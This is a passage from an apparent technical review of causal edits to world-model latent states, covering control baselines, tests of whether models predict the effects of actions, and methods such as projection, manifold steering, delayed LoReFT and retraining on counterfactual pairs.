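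Randomly flipping the signs of the rows of $D$ would be useless for testing Liu and Chen's subspace, because its directions depend on $D$ only through $D^{\top}D$, which the flips leave unchanged. A better control would shuffle the requests among the examples before fitting the formula for $c$. This would keep the subspace and the size of the edits similar but break the link between each request and its edit.

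A baseline also needs more than one random edit. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction changed the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The intended edits had much larger effects, so the conclusion still held, but a weaker real effect could easily have been missed. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) drew 20 directions for each control and found that the control effects averaged close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the real edits. Even 20 is few for a formal test, because the p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%, when the real edit beats all of them, and it can't be lower.

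### The position edits that seemed to work

Liu and Chen also tried to edit position, shifting one coordinate of one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 and leaving the velocities unchanged. The rollouts passed the basic test in all three development models at every shift size. Taken by itself, this looks better than the velocity result, where only two of three fresh models passed.

But random edits and leaving the state unedited also passed in all three models at every size. When Liu and Chen required the intended edit to be distinguishable from an edit to the wrong disc, the intended edit passed in none of the models.

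The published error limits suggest why. Liu and Chen divide each error by the typical spread of that coordinate, which is between 0.56 and 0.69 for positions. If they scored position edits in the same way as velocity edits, the limit for the edited coordinate was 0.39 without contact. Ignoring even the largest request gives an error of at most

$$\frac{0.20}{0.56} \approx 0.36$$

which is within the limit. The average error over the next 12 steps would be about 0.13, also well below its limit of 0.29. The largest shift was smaller than a disc's radius of 0.25, so the test could hardly tell whether the disc had moved.

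The result therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a usable representation of position, and Liu and Chen don't claim that it does. Larger shifts would be a fairer test, although they might move the state further from the training data.

The same arithmetic makes the velocity result a little less impressive. Ignoring a velocity request of 0.066 or 0.132 gives an error of at most 0.37, which is also within the limit. Only the largest request, if ignored, reliably gives an error above the limit. If the three sizes are equally common, an editor that did nothing could pass in up to two-thirds of the no-contact runs. The third fresh model's 71.1% is barely better than that. The no-edit control fails because of the 80% requirement, so it is better to compare a pass rate with the no-edit rate than with zero.

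### Coordinates that lose the edit

As in Chen and Liu's two-disc model, the successful edits soon left their original directions. Liu and Chen measured how fast by fitting a linear approximation to one step of the dynamics and calculating how much of the influence of a change inside the four-dimensional subspace stays there. Between 1.6% and 2.8% stayed, measured by squared size, depending on the models' training data. An even spread over all 192 dimensions would leave $4/192$, or 2.1%, so after one step the original directions hold only about an even share of the influence. Someone watching only those four coordinates would think the edit had vanished.

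Closeness to the native counterfactual state is not a reliable substitute for a rollout either. For the double velocity edits, Liu and Chen measured the distance between the editor's change, $u$, and the native change projected onto the same four directions, $v$:

$$E = \frac{2\lVert u - v\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert + \lVert v\rVert}$$

In one group of three models, the median distance was 0.63 and 90.1% of the edits passed. In another, the median was 0.77 and 98.0% passed. If $u$ and $v$ were equally long, these distances would correspond to angles of about 37° and 45°, so neither group was especially close. Two groups are too few to establish how distance and success are generally related, but they show that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee a better rollout. Some of the mismatch may lie in directions that hardly affect the discs' paths.

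### Can the model predict ordinary interventions?

These controls assume that the model can predict what should happen after a change. Liu and Chen could check this with the native counterfactual state, partly because their model had been trained on sudden changes in velocity. In real Breakout games the ball never jumps across the screen, so for a model trained only on those games, the native counterfactual state may itself be off-distribution. Actions are a better starting point, because every model of this kind has been trained on them. If a model can't predict what happens when the agent presses left instead of right, there is little reason to trust its response to an edited latent.

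A model can have low prediction error and still get the effect of an action wrong. Suppose a robot would run at 5.0 metres per second without a certain action and 5.1 with it, and the model predicts 4.95 without it and 4.90 with it. Both predictions are within 4% of the truth, but they imply that the action slows the robot down. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a model can get low error by relying on visual inertia, the tendency of scenes to continue as they were, while barely responding to the action.

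Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, change an action slightly in both the simulator and the model, then compute the relative error of the model's predicted effect, as Francisco and colleagues did for latent edits. A constant bias in the predictions cancels out, because it is present with and without the change. They retrained only the dynamics of TD-MPC2 on different recordings. Adding noise to the actions in expert recordings left the ordinary prediction error similar, but reduced the error in predicted effects by about 16% on a pushing task and 48% on inserting a peg. Their method requires resetting the environment to exactly the same state, so for now it works only in simulation.

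Vakalis's audit adds two checks on the readout before comparing the model's predicted effect of an action with the real one. The readout must recover the variable of interest from the latent of the current frame, and it must detect the action's real effect from the latents of the frames that actually followed. Without these checks, errors in the readout could be mistaken for errors in the model's dynamics.

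In the Cheetah task, a simulated robot runs, and the variable was its torso speed five steps later. Vakalis tested LeWorldModel and PreJEPA, the family of five predictors that share one image encoder. Vakalis fixed the readouts and thresholds on 48 sets of situations and tested each model on 96 others, with three starting states and six action comparisons per set. The table gives $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and a score below 0 is worse than predicting no effect.

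| Task and models | Current value | Real effect | Model's predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWorldModels | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA models | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, three LeWorldModels | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

The first row gives the figures for the LeWorldModel failure described earlier, in which the models encoded the robot's speed but mispredicted how actions would change it. The predicted effects were 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and nearly at right angles to the real ones, which is enough to explain the scores. If a predicted effect is at right angles to the real one and $g$ times as long, the squared error is $1 + g^2$ times that of predicting nothing, so

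$$R^2 = 1 - (1 + g^2) = -g^2$$

For $g$ between 1.7 and 2.6, this gives scores from −2.9 to −6.8, close to what Vakalis observed.

The PreJEPA models had the milder problem of shrinking the effects of actions almost to nothing, so they did about as well as a guess of no effect. For all five, the readout still did reliably worse on the predicted latents than on the latents of the real outcome. The same was true of all the LeWorldModels on both tasks.

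The Cheetah scores call for caution because the readout recovered only 13% to 20% of the variance in the real effects, and the worst predictions came from the task with the weakest readout. Vakalis also trained the readout on latents of real frames, so it may misread predicted latents, which can differ slightly. On another set of Cheetah situations, the readout couldn't detect the real effects at all when the robot followed its trained policy, so Vakalis gave no verdict on LeWorldModel's predictions there. Still, the results are bad enough that nobody should assume a world model predicts the effects of interventions correctly just because a probe can read its latents.

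For someone editing a latent, these failures are easy to mistake for failures of the edit. In a model that shrinks every effect, a perfectly good edit would seem to snap back. In one that exaggerates effects and sends them in the wrong direction, the same edit would seem to cause a hallucination. Let $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ be the change that an edit produces in the rollout, $\Delta_{\text{native}}$ the change produced by the native counterfactual state, and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ the change in the simulator. Then

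$$\Delta_{\text{edit}} - \Delta_{\text{true}} = (\Delta_{\text{edit}} - \Delta_{\text{native}}) + (\Delta_{\text{native}} - \Delta_{\text{true}})$$

The first bracket is the error that the edit adds, and the second is the error that the model makes even when it receives the change through its ordinary input. Suppose the simulator moves the ball 10 pixels further left, the native rollout moves it 4, and the edited rollout moves it 5. The edited rollout is 5 pixels short, but the native rollout is 6 short, so improving the edit is unlikely to help much. If the edited rollout moved the ball 10 pixels, it would match the simulator only because a 6-pixel error in the edit had cancelled a 6-pixel error in the model.

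## Producing edits that stay natural

Most of the edits described so far used arithmetic on a latent state, and many of their problems arose because the result was a state the model would never have produced. The remedies differ in what they constrain and what they require.

| Remedy | What it constrains | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Change the observation | The whole state, because the encoder computes it | A simulator, or another way to produce the changed frames |
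| Project the edited state | Its distance from natural states | Natural states of the intended kind |
| Counterfactual latent loss | Which subspace an edit swaps | Natural states labelled with the relevant variables |
| Manifold steering | The path from the old value to the new one | Known values of the variable, such as positions |
| Delayed LoReFT | The frames that follow the edit | The correct later frames, and gradients through the rollout |
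| Retrain the world model | How the model responds to changes | New training, usually with a simulator |

### Changing what the model sees

The simplest remedy is to edit the simulator instead of the latent state: the researcher moves the ball, renders the new frame and has the model encode it. This produces the native counterfactual state, which has appeared so far mainly as a benchmark but is often the best edit available. The encoder outputs legal codes and adjusts every number that depends on the ball's position, including numbers the researcher doesn't know about.

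In a model with memory, changing a single frame still makes the ball seem to jump. It's better to change the game several frames earlier and render every frame from then on, so that the memory is also built from frames in which the ball travelled to the left. Liu and Chen changed only the last observation before the rollout, but they changed a disc's velocity and not its position, and their main models had trained on such changes.

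Sometimes this remedy is impossible. Nobody can replay a recording of a real robot with one object moved. A frame also can't show everything a latent state may contain, such as the model's uncertainty about where a hidden ball will reappear. In the middle of a rollout there is no observation to change, so the researcher has to restart from the last real frame.

Changing the observation also reveals less about any particular part of the network. If the agent now goes left, the model must use the ball's position somewhere, but the new frame has changed the codes, the memory and the later layers. To test one component, the researcher can copy only its value from the native counterfactual state into the original run. The researcher can also start from the native counterfactual state and reset the component to its original value. If the agent still goes left, the rest of the state is enough to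 produce the move. Both tests create a hybrid of two states, which may be unnatural.

### Projecting the state after the edit

A researcher who has to edit the latent directly can make the edit and then move the result to the nearest natural state. One version, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* mentions, fits a flat surface to natural states of the intended class. If $m$ is the average of those states and the columns of $V$ are the main directions in which they vary, the projected state is

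$$h_{\text{proj}} = m + VV^{\top}(h' - m)$$

where $h'$ is the edited state.

In the earlier two-coordinate example with the arm and the block, the edited state was (1.5, −1). Projecting it onto the line of natural states gives (0.25, 0.25) in one step. In the snap-back example, the dynamics took several steps to reach the same point.

Grant and colleagues tried projection only on their four-number network, where it removed the edit's effect. That doesn't show whether projected edits can still work as intended in a real model. A state projected onto a convex hull may also still be unnatural, because the hull can contain unnatural states.

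### Training the edit to land near natural states

Distributed alignment search learns which subspace to swap by checking whether the swap produces the right behaviour. Its usual loss does not discourage unnatural states. Grant and colleagues add the counterfactual latent loss to discourage them.

Suppose the recipient has the ball on the right and the paddle in the centre, and the donor has the ball on the left. After the swap, the state should encode a ball on the left and a paddle in the centre. The researcher finds natural states with those two values and averages them to get a target, $h_{CL}$. For an edited state $\hat{h}$, the loss is

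$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{CL} \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h} \cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert \hat{h} \rVert\, \lVert h_{CL} \rVert}$$

The first term penalizes distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The full training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the naturalness term. Training changes only the choice of subspace and keeps the model's weights frozen.

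In the 7-billion-parameter language model mentioned earlier, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the Earth Mover's Distance between edited and natural states without reducing swap accuracy. Grant and colleagues then tried a synthetic task with ten classes, arranged on a two-by-five grid, and 16 added dimensions of noise. Here they dropped the behaviour term and applied the new loss only within the subspaces that carry the variables. The distance along the two meaningful dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.7% with the behaviour loss and 99.88% with the new one.

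The smaller distance is expected, since the loss pulls edited states towards natural ones. The more interesting results are that accuracy didn't fall and that the learned subspaces transferred better. When Grant and colleagues trained on one cluster of classes and tested on another, the new loss gave more accurate swaps than the behaviour loss.

The synthetic task is also unusually favourable because every combination of the two variables occurs. If a combination never occurs, such as a hole in Breakout's wall with a score of zero, there are no natural states to average. Even when such states exist, their average may lie off the manifold, as explained in the discussion of mean ablation. Grant and colleagues describe the test settings as narrow and note that the loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence.

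### Following the curve

Manifold steering, the method of Wurgaft and colleagues, starts from the observation that natural states for a variable often lie along a curve. The researcher averages the states for each value of the variable and fits a smooth curve $s(u)$ through the averages, where $u$ is the value, such as a position. Ordinary linear steering from $h_0$ to $h_1$ uses the straight line between them, while manifold steering changes $u$ and reads the state off the curve:

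$$\pi_{\text{linear}}(t) = (1-t)h_0 + t h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{manifold}}(t) = s\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big)$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, both paths run from the old state to the new one.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The model's states for the seven days form a loop. Moving the state in a straight line across the loop made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, while moving it along the curve, which is called manifold steering, took the answer through the days in order. They scored each path by how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without edits. Manifold steering reduced this score from 0.93 to 0.34 for weekdays and from 13.49 to 5.21 for people's ages. The average improvement over four tasks was a factor of 2.8.

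They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths followed the curve of natural activations better than straight lines did. For weekdays, the $R^2$ was 0.77, against 0.42 for straight lines. This suggests that the curve matters for the model's computation and isn't just a feature of how its activations are arranged.

The two paths end at the same state, so the comparison is less relevant to someone who only wants the final value. The method is most useful for values between the two endpoints, or for values that fall between the ones in the data. Each point on the curve is an average over many inputs, so replacing the original state with it can erase other information that state contained. Adding only the difference $s(u_1) - s(u_0)$ to the original state keeps more of that information, but the result may leave the manifold.

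Wurgaft and colleagues also tried manifold steering on a small recurrent world model of Mountain Car, in which a car must build momentum to climb out of a valley. They collected encoder activations from 100 runs, fitted a curve to them by position, and steered from a position of −0.4 to 0.4 in 20 steps. The decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. With linear steering, the car was blurred or its position was ambiguous partway along, and then it suddenly appeared at the end.

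The curve in this model folds back on itself, so the wall at one end of the track and the goal near the other have neighbouring activations. An edit can therefore be small in latent space and still move the car most of the way across the track. Straight-line distances between activations correlated at only 0.06 with distances between the corresponding outputs, while distances along the curve correlated at 0.99. The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "outputs" in this experiment are probabilities that Wurgaft and colleagues calculated from the encoder activations, so the two sets of distances aren't independent. The decoded frames are better evidence, but they only show the car during the steering and don't show what the model predicts if it continues from an edited state.

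The method requires knowing the variable's values in advance, which is easy for a car's position but much harder for something like an agent's plan. It also requires enough data to fit the curve, and poor coverage may be one reason the path-following editor based on this method did badly in the rollout tests.

### Rewarding what happens later

A natural-looking edit can still fade or cause errors during a rollout. Yao and colleagues therefore trained an editor on what follows the edit. The ordinary version of LoReFT minimizes the error in the edited frame. Delayed LoReFT has the same form, but it lets the frozen world model run for four more steps and minimizes the average error in those frames:

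$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{delayed}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \ell(\hat{o}_{t+k},\, o_{t+k})$$

Here $\hat{o}_{t+k}$ is a predicted frame, $o_{t+k}$ is the real one, and $\ell$ is the mean squared error over pixels. The gradient passes back through all four steps of the dynamics, so training takes more compute, but the editor works the same way afterwards.

The table compares the two versions by their gain over an unedited rollout, in percentage points, with the ordinary version first in each cell.

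| Model and task | At the edit | Steps 1–8 | Steps 17–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | −0.50 → −0.27 | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.31 → 1.21 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 0.02 → 0.34 | 0.32 → 3.24 | 0.01 → 1.20 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 0.66 → −8.67 | 0.39 → −1.17 | 2.29 → 1.13 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | −0.21 → −0.06 | −0.12 → −0.17 | −0.16 → −0.23 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 2.57 → 2.39 | 3.22 → 3.46 | 4.56 → 4.89 |
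| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.30 → 0.14 | 0.21 → 0.67 |
| STORM, Crafter | −1.27 → −3.73 | −1.07 → −0.60 | −1.88 → −1.63 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 0.82 → −1.21 | 0.59 → 0.75 | 1.45 → 1.16 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 0.03 → −1.51 | 0.08 → −1.06 | −0.26 → 0.00 |

Delayed LoReFT did better than ordinary LoReFT in three of the nine cases at the edit, five over the next eight steps and six late in the rollout. We would hope for this pattern, but doing better in five or six cases out of nine could easily be luck. Doing better than the ordinary version also doesn't mean that the edit helped. Over the first eight steps, the ordinary version improved predictions in seven cases and the delayed version in only five. The one large improvement from delaying was for DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the gain rose from 0.32 points to 3.24, about a third of the gain from reference patching.

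The worst result was for DIAMOND on CoinRun, where a gain of 0.66 points at the edit became a drop of 8.67. This may be partly because the loss function starts at $k = 1$, so it doesn't penalize damage to the edited frame itself. Including that frame in the loss average would be easy to try. It might not fix everything, since the average gain over the next eight steps also turned negative, even though the loss function covers the first four.

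Training on consequences doesn't keep the state natural either. If an unnatural state produces good frames, training rewards the editor for using it, even if the state works through a hidden pathway. That's acceptable if the goal is better predictions, but not if the goal is to learn how the model normally works.

### Training the world model on changes

The remedies so far work with an existing world model, but researchers can also train the model on the kinds of change they want to make. Liu and Chen trained three models on each of three datasets, using the same architecture and training budget throughout. They then edited the observation to change both velocity components of one disc and measured how well each model predicted what followed.

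| Training data | Median error at the end of the rollout | Runs that passed | Additivity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trajectories | 0.179 | 88.1% | 0.858 |
| Also changes to one velocity component | 0.130 | 95.7% | 0.624 |
| Also changes to both components at once | 0.050 | 96.1% | 0.495 |

The models trained only on ordinary trajectories already passed most of the time, so the extra data mainly made the predictions more accurate. Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because the third set contains the same kind of change as the test.

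The last column is more relevant to latent edits. Liu and Chen measured how the latent state moves when each velocity component changes separately, added the two movements, and compared the sum with the joint movement, when both components change together. An error of zero would mean that a researcher could combine two edits by adding them. If the sum and the joint movement were equally long, the errors in the table would correspond to angles of about 51°, 36° and 29° between them. Each error is the median of three models, and some of the most broadly trained models had larger errors than some trained less broadly.

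Latent edits also improved. When Liu and Chen changed both components with their four-direction edits, the typical rollout error was 0.157 for the second set of models and 0.125 for the third.

Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, train on pairs of futures instead. They save the complete state of a simulator, then run it once with an action $a$ and once with a reference action $a_0$, such as doing nothing. Everything else is the same, including the random numbers, so any difference between the two futures is the effect of the action. The model learns to predict this difference:

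$$\Delta z = z^{a} - z^{a_0}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\Delta} = \lVert \Delta\hat{z} - \Delta z \rVert^2$$

The comparison model trained on the same frames from both futures but treated them as separate examples, so any advantage over it comes from comparing the futures, not from more data.

Resani and Shi further trained a LeWorldModel on 10,000 pairs from Push-T, half of which included an action that moved the block. The model's error in predicted effects was then 28.4% lower than the comparison model's. On a more typical test set, where only 6.5% of actions moved the block, the advantage shrank to 11.2%, and for the pairs in which the block moved, the error in its predicted displacement was 3% higher. Training on natural sequences of actions instead reduced the error in the block's predicted displacement by 13.5% on a similar test set. It evidently matters that the training pairs resemble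 the changes the model will face later.

The method can also make ordinary predictions worse. In a task where a robot finger pushes a block, models trained from scratch with the new loss predicted effects about 20% more accurately after the block's mass and friction changed, but their ordinary prediction error was 51% to 53% higher. When Resani and Shi added the loss to an already trained model, ordinary error changed by between −4% and +2%, and the model still predicted effects about 13% more accurately under the changed physics. Starting from a trained model therefore looks safer. Each pair requires two runs of a simulator that can restore its exact state, which rules out most work with real robots.

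Resani and Shi tested their method on actions rather than latent edits, but it could help with edits too, because it targets the kind of failure Vakalis found in LeWorldModel, where the model mispredicted the effects of actions. The method should also work for changes to the scene. A researcher would save the game, move the ball in one copy, run both copies with the same actions, and train on the difference between them.

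### Latents with a causal graph

Editing would be much simpler if the latent state had a separate variable for each part of the scene and a graph of which variables affect which. The researcher would change one variable, and the graph would determine what else should change. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, add a module meant to provide this structure. It converts the latent state into variables connected by a graph without loops, then converts them back before the dynamics model predicts the next state. During training, an additional loss ties the variables to the simulator's true state.

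To test the module, Ding and colleagues changed a simulator's state, ran the simulator one step, and checked whether the model's prediction matched the true outcome better than it matched the other candidates. In a simulation of three bodies under gravity, the module raised one model's success rate from 11% to 41%. Across all 32 combinations of model and task, the rate rose in 21, fell in 10 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was in a chemistry task, from 52.6% to 35.9%. The module also sometimes made ordinary predictions worse, and in the worst case their success rate fell from 99.5% to 16.0%.

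The causal graph may also contribute less than these results suggest. In a separate test on the gravity task, the success rate rose from 11.5% for the basic model to 31.0% with the full method. It was still 27.7% when the causal module was bypassed and the rest of the training procedure was kept, so most of the gain in this test came from something other than the graph. With the loss that ties the variables to the simulator's state removed, the rate was 26.7%, but success on ordinary predictions fell from 91% to 9%. The approach therefore depends heavily on having the true state during training.

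A synthetic experiment by Resani and Shi shows why the right structure doesn't appear by itself. They gave a model separate slots for four objects and three irrelevant variables, and encouraged it to route each action through a single slot. The model used a single slot, but it was always one for an irrelevant variable. After training with labels showing which object responded first, and a small change to the model's settings, it used the right object's slot in 99.95% of cases.

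Neither paper edited the structured latents directly. It is still an open question whether changing one of these variables gives a cleaner rollout than adding a direction to an ordinary latent.

### Naturalness against separation

All of these remedies face the same difficulty, because keeping an edited state natural means preserving the correlations in the training data, and an edit is often meant to break one of them.

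In the two-coordinate example, suppose the requested edit puts the arm at 1.5. With a correlation of 0.95, the most natural position for the block is $0.95 \times 1.5 \approx 1.43$, which gives a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2.25. To stay below the 95% threshold of 5.99, the block has to be at about 0.82 or higher. The block started at −1, so it must move at least about 1.82 units while the arm moves 2.5. No edit in this example can move the arm that far without moving the block and still be natural.

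Whether an edit should change two correlated variables together depends on where the correlation comes from. In Breakout, the score and the missing bricks go together because of the rules. An edit that changes one without the other produces an impossible game state, so it's right to let both change. In Push-T, the arm and the block move together because of how people recorded the data. A simulator can place them independently, so it makes sense to ask what the model would do if only one had moved.

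Changing the observation doesn't automatically answer that question. The new frame is a valid picture of a possible scene, but the model may never have learned to represent that scene. The encoder might convert it into a more familiar one, as Hansen and Wang's model did with a new maze, or produce a latent that the dynamics were never trained on. The researcher should check that the resulting state encodes both positions correctly before using it as the target for a latent edit.

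An edited state doesn't have to stay natural if the researcher can show that the divergence doesn't undermine the claim. Forcing the state back towards natural ones would then change other variables for no benefit.

Retraining is the only remedy that adds to the set of situations the model represents. If the training data includes frames with the arm and block placed independently, a state with only the block moved can become natural. But retraining produces a different model, which is fine for building a simulator that supports clean edits. Someone trying to explain why an existing agent acted as it did would also need evidence that the original model works the same way.
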